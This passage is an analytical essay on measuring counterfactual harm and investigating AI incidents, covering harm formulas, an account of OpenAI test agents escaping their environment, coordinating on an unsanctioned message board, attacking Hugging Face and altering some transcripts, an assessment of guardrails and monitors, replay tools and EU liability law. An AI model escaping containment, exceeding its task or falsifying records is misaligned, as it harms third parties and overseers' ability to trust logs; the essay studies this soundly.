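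Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a measure. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. To make this precise, they choose a default action, ā, for the comparison. If the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)).

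The sum covers every outcome y* the default action could have led to, and U measures how well off the person is. The maximum counts outcomes where the default would have been worse as zero, so they don't cancel out harm in other outcomes.

Let U be 1 if a customer keeps her data and 0 if she loses it. The harm of the deletion is the probability that the default action would have saved the data, which depends heavily on which action counts as the default. If the default is to ask, the harm is between 0.5 and 1. If the default is to leave the volume alone, and an untouched volume never loses data, the harm is 1. But if the company had used a script that deleted every volume that looked unused, someone might argue that deletion is the default, and then the harm is 0.

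Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. By analogy, the default for the maintenance agent might be what a competent engineer would have done. Deciding what that is requires a judgment about professional standards, which even complete logs would not provide.

The measure can also distinguish between actions that have the same success rate. Suppose half the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent survival rate, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered without it. These patients make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent of the total, so the second treatment's expected harm is 0.1, while the first's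 is 0.

The two stories about the staff differ in the same way. In both, deleting instead of asking raises the rate of data loss by 30 percentage points. If the human approves requests carelessly, deletion harms 30 percent of customers and benefits nobody. If she is an over-eager cleaner, deletion harms 60 percent and benefits 30 percent, who would have lost their data if the agent had asked. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An agent that considers only expected utility would therefore treat the two situations as equivalent.

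### OpenAI's claim about its guardrails

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Agents escaped the isolated test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It supports this counterfactual with evidence about three safeguards.

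One safeguard is a set of systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity tasks and block them before they reach the model. OpenAI says that in evaluations, these systems would have flagged what the agents wrote during the test. This is plausible, but the test itself asked the agents to write working attacks, so a safeguard that flags such text would probably also have flagged an agent that followed the rules. OpenAI might have had no usable test with the safeguard switched on, so the comparison is little help in judging whether it could have run the same test safely.

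The main outside account of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators thought these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the investigation did not cover whether the safeguards would have prevented the attack.

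Another safeguard is the product's system prompt and the software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the prompt and software from one of its products could reduce that rate to less than 1 percent of its original level. OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one part of the technical report and as Codex, its coding agent, in another.

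These experiments measure a tendency, possibly in a different model. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. It stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack on 25 July, and METR reports that OpenAI's own researchers could no longer run it.

Even a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of taking part might not have prevented the attack. If the agents had acted independently, about seven of the roughly 700 that took part would still have done so on average, and the chance that none would have is about 1 in 1,000. But the agents influenced one another, and many joined after others had shared their results. A test that runs agents one at a time can't show whether seven agents would have achieved nothing or recruited hundreds more.

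The third safeguard is a separate model that reviews commands requiring special permission before they run. It can block a command or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Of the three evaluations, this one comes closest to testing what would have happened, because it uses the agents' actual actions.

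However, each record reliably shows what would have happened only up to the first blocked command. After that, the agent would have read a refusal and done something else. The proportion of dangerous actions flagged therefore matters less than how early the first flag came and what the agent would have tried next. OpenAI would have to run the agents with the reviewer in place to find out what they would have tried.

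### Detection and the human response

A guardrail that only detects a problem depends on people to act, unlike one that blocks commands. OpenAI's timeline gives some evidence of how its staff responded to alarms.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of test and found that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, another alert followed a crash of that service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and made other fixes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July after a further alert, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

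So even if the guardrails would certainly have detected the attack, the probability that detection would have prevented it depends on what the staff would have done. Neither response to the two earlier alerts prevented what followed, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate. But a warning that agents were breaking into another company might have prompted more urgent action than one about network activity. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

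Its new procedure makes the human response more predictable. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff should pause the experiment unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they follow this rule, a future investigator will have less need to guess what a particular person would have decided.

### Seven hundred agents and an incomplete record

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Removing any one agent probably would not have stopped the attack, so no agent individually counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though together they caused the harm. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Even the agent that started the main message board might not count as a cause, because others had set up a different one about five hours earlier.

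*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a definition of harm based on actual causation instead of the but-for comparison. Theories of actual causation usually count an event as a cause if it makes a difference when we hold certain other facts fixed. For example, one agent's contribution might have been decisive if several others had stayed out. The definition also compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, not with the result of a default action. Richens and colleagues accept that their simple measure doesn't suit every case and offer a more complicated version that tracks the path from action to outcome.

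The but-for test works better on conditions that the agents shared, because changing one of them could have affected hundreds of agents. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that impossible tasks caused much of the misbehaviour, and engineers could check by running the evaluation without them in a secure environment. They would need to repeat the whole evaluation several times, because one agent's discovery can redirect hundreds of others, as happened on 11 July.

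An exact replay is probably impossible. The investigators couldn't run the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. Each agent's context included messages from other agents, so a replay would need the exact order in which they wrote and read them, but the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and METR could reconstruct them only approximately. The agents had also interacted with Hugging Face's live systems, which nobody can restore to their earlier state.

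The records were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined, METR found that an agent had made the record differ from what the computer had done. All the cases it detected were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's finding and OpenAI's statement could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators read.

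According to METR, the agents couldn't use this kind of falsification to read anything that was missing from the transcript, so a falsified transcript can still contain what the network read, which is what an investigator needs to re-run the policy. But its record of what the agent did to the outside world is wrong. The investigator could therefore reproduce the agent's choices perfectly and still misunderstand their effects. To check the effects, she needs records that the agent couldn't alter, such as the victim's logs.

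### Questioning a decision program

A replay tests one altered situation at a time. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called soid that lets an investigator ask how a decision program would behave across a whole range of situations. Soid uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of specific numbers and produces a logical formula for each path the program could take. An automated theorem prover then uses these formulas to answer the investigator's questions.

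She can ask what the program did, what it might have done, and what it would have done. The program "might" have made a decision if at least one situation in the range leads to it, and "would" have made it if all of them do. If the answer to a "would" question is no, the tool gives her a counterexample, which can help her decide what to ask next.

In the paper's main example, a self-driving car sees another car signalling a right turn and enters a junction without the right of way. The other car goes straight on, and the two collide. Three very different designs could have led to this crash, and they can be told apart by asking two questions.

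| Design of the car | Might it have stayed put if the other car's signal had been different? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable: it relied on the signal | Yes | No |
| Impatient: it disregarded the risk | No | No |
| Malicious: it looks for chances to cause crashes | No | Yes, to lure the other car in front of it |

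Judson and colleagues deliberately leave out a model of the environment. The investigator can change the situation at a chosen moment without explaining how the change came about, and the tool works out what the program would decide without predicting how other cars would react. The researchers argue that what an agent would have tried to do reveals its purpose better than what would have happened next. Because the tool leaves out those reactions, it can't show whether a different decision would have avoided the crash.

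An investigator could treat the agent's random number as one more input. If she knows only that the single-threshold program drew a number below 0.6, she can say that the maintenance agent might have asked a human if there had been a warning, since only some numbers in that range would have led it to ask.

She can also test a sample of reasonable wordings of the warning. In principle, she could ask about all of them at once, but Judson and colleagues tested their tool on small decision programs in a laboratory, and proving something about every possible wording for a large language model is far beyond current methods.

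### This run or the agent's tendency

The question about arriving first concerns a situation that never happened. It matters only if responsibility depends on what the car tends to do as well as what it did in this crash.

There is a good argument for looking at tendencies. A company that leaves out a warning seems equally careless whether the agent then draws 0.2 or 0.45, because it can't know the number in advance. Judson and colleagues similarly suggest judging a company by whether it released a program whose behaviour is consistent with an intent to harm. A company can also measure a tendency before anything goes wrong, and outsiders can measure it afterwards without the original noise.

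METR's proposals for future investigations also focus on tendencies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

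But compensation depends on what happened in a particular run. The missing warning harmed the customer if it would have saved her data in that run, even if warnings often fail, but not if the agent would have deleted the volume anyway. Fresh-noise tests can't distinguish these cases. When a failure is rare, they can also make almost any change appear to prevent it, because the failure is unlikely to recur in a rerun.

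The single run isn't enough to establish responsibility. With the same noise, adding an irrelevant sentence might also have stopped the deletion, but nobody would hold the company responsible for leaving that sentence out. A more sensible test requires both that the omission raised the risk of this kind of harm and that the deletion wouldn't have happened without it. Negligence law similarly distinguishes failing to take reasonable care from causing the damage.

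If the random number is lost, a court can still establish that the omission raised the risk, but not that it caused a particular customer's loss. It could then award each customer a share of her loss equal to the probability that the warning would have saved her data. In the 100 incidents above, the company would pay for the equivalent of 25 to 50 full losses, the same as if perfect records had shown which customers the warning would have helped. Some customers would receive too much and others too little, but the company would no longer save money by discarding the random numbers.

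### Who can run the replay

The developer usually has the weights, the serving software and the logs, and the victim usually has none. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's own analysis identified roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could study what the agents had done to its systems, but it could not test what they would have done under different conditions. Even the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and METR agreed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account.

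Being able to replay the agent gives the developer an advantage, because a replay can show that omitting a warning made no difference to the harm. The developer can run the agent privately with the warning added, publish the result if the agent still causes the harm, and say nothing if the warning would have changed its behaviour. If a developer has the records for a replay but doesn't present one, a court should at least ask why.

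The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring high-risk systems to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The maintenance agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk unless it helped to keep critical infrastructure safe. The rules also don't specifically require anyone to save random numbers, the sampler's code or the state of the batch, so a log could comply with them and still be no use for an exact replay.

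After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This requirement helps preserve the weights, but it can't recover a random number that the software never saved.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

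The directive also eases the burden of proving causation. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. It must also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

If a vendor had sold the maintenance agent with defective instructions, for example, a customer might not have to prove that a warning would have changed the agent's choice or that her data would have been saved if the agent had asked. The vendor would then have a reason to keep the random numbers, because it could use them in a replay to show that the agent would have deleted the volume anyway.

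However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A customer who lost family photographs could claim, but Hugging Face or a business that lost its accounts would have to rely on contracts or on national negligence law, where the claimant usually has to prove causation.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. Replay is best able to test this link, which here is between the missing warning and the deletion. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

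It is also unclear whether a court that orders disclosure could require the developer to run the agent again, or only to hand over existing records. If only the developer can run the model, those records may be of little use to the victim unless the court can order a rerun.
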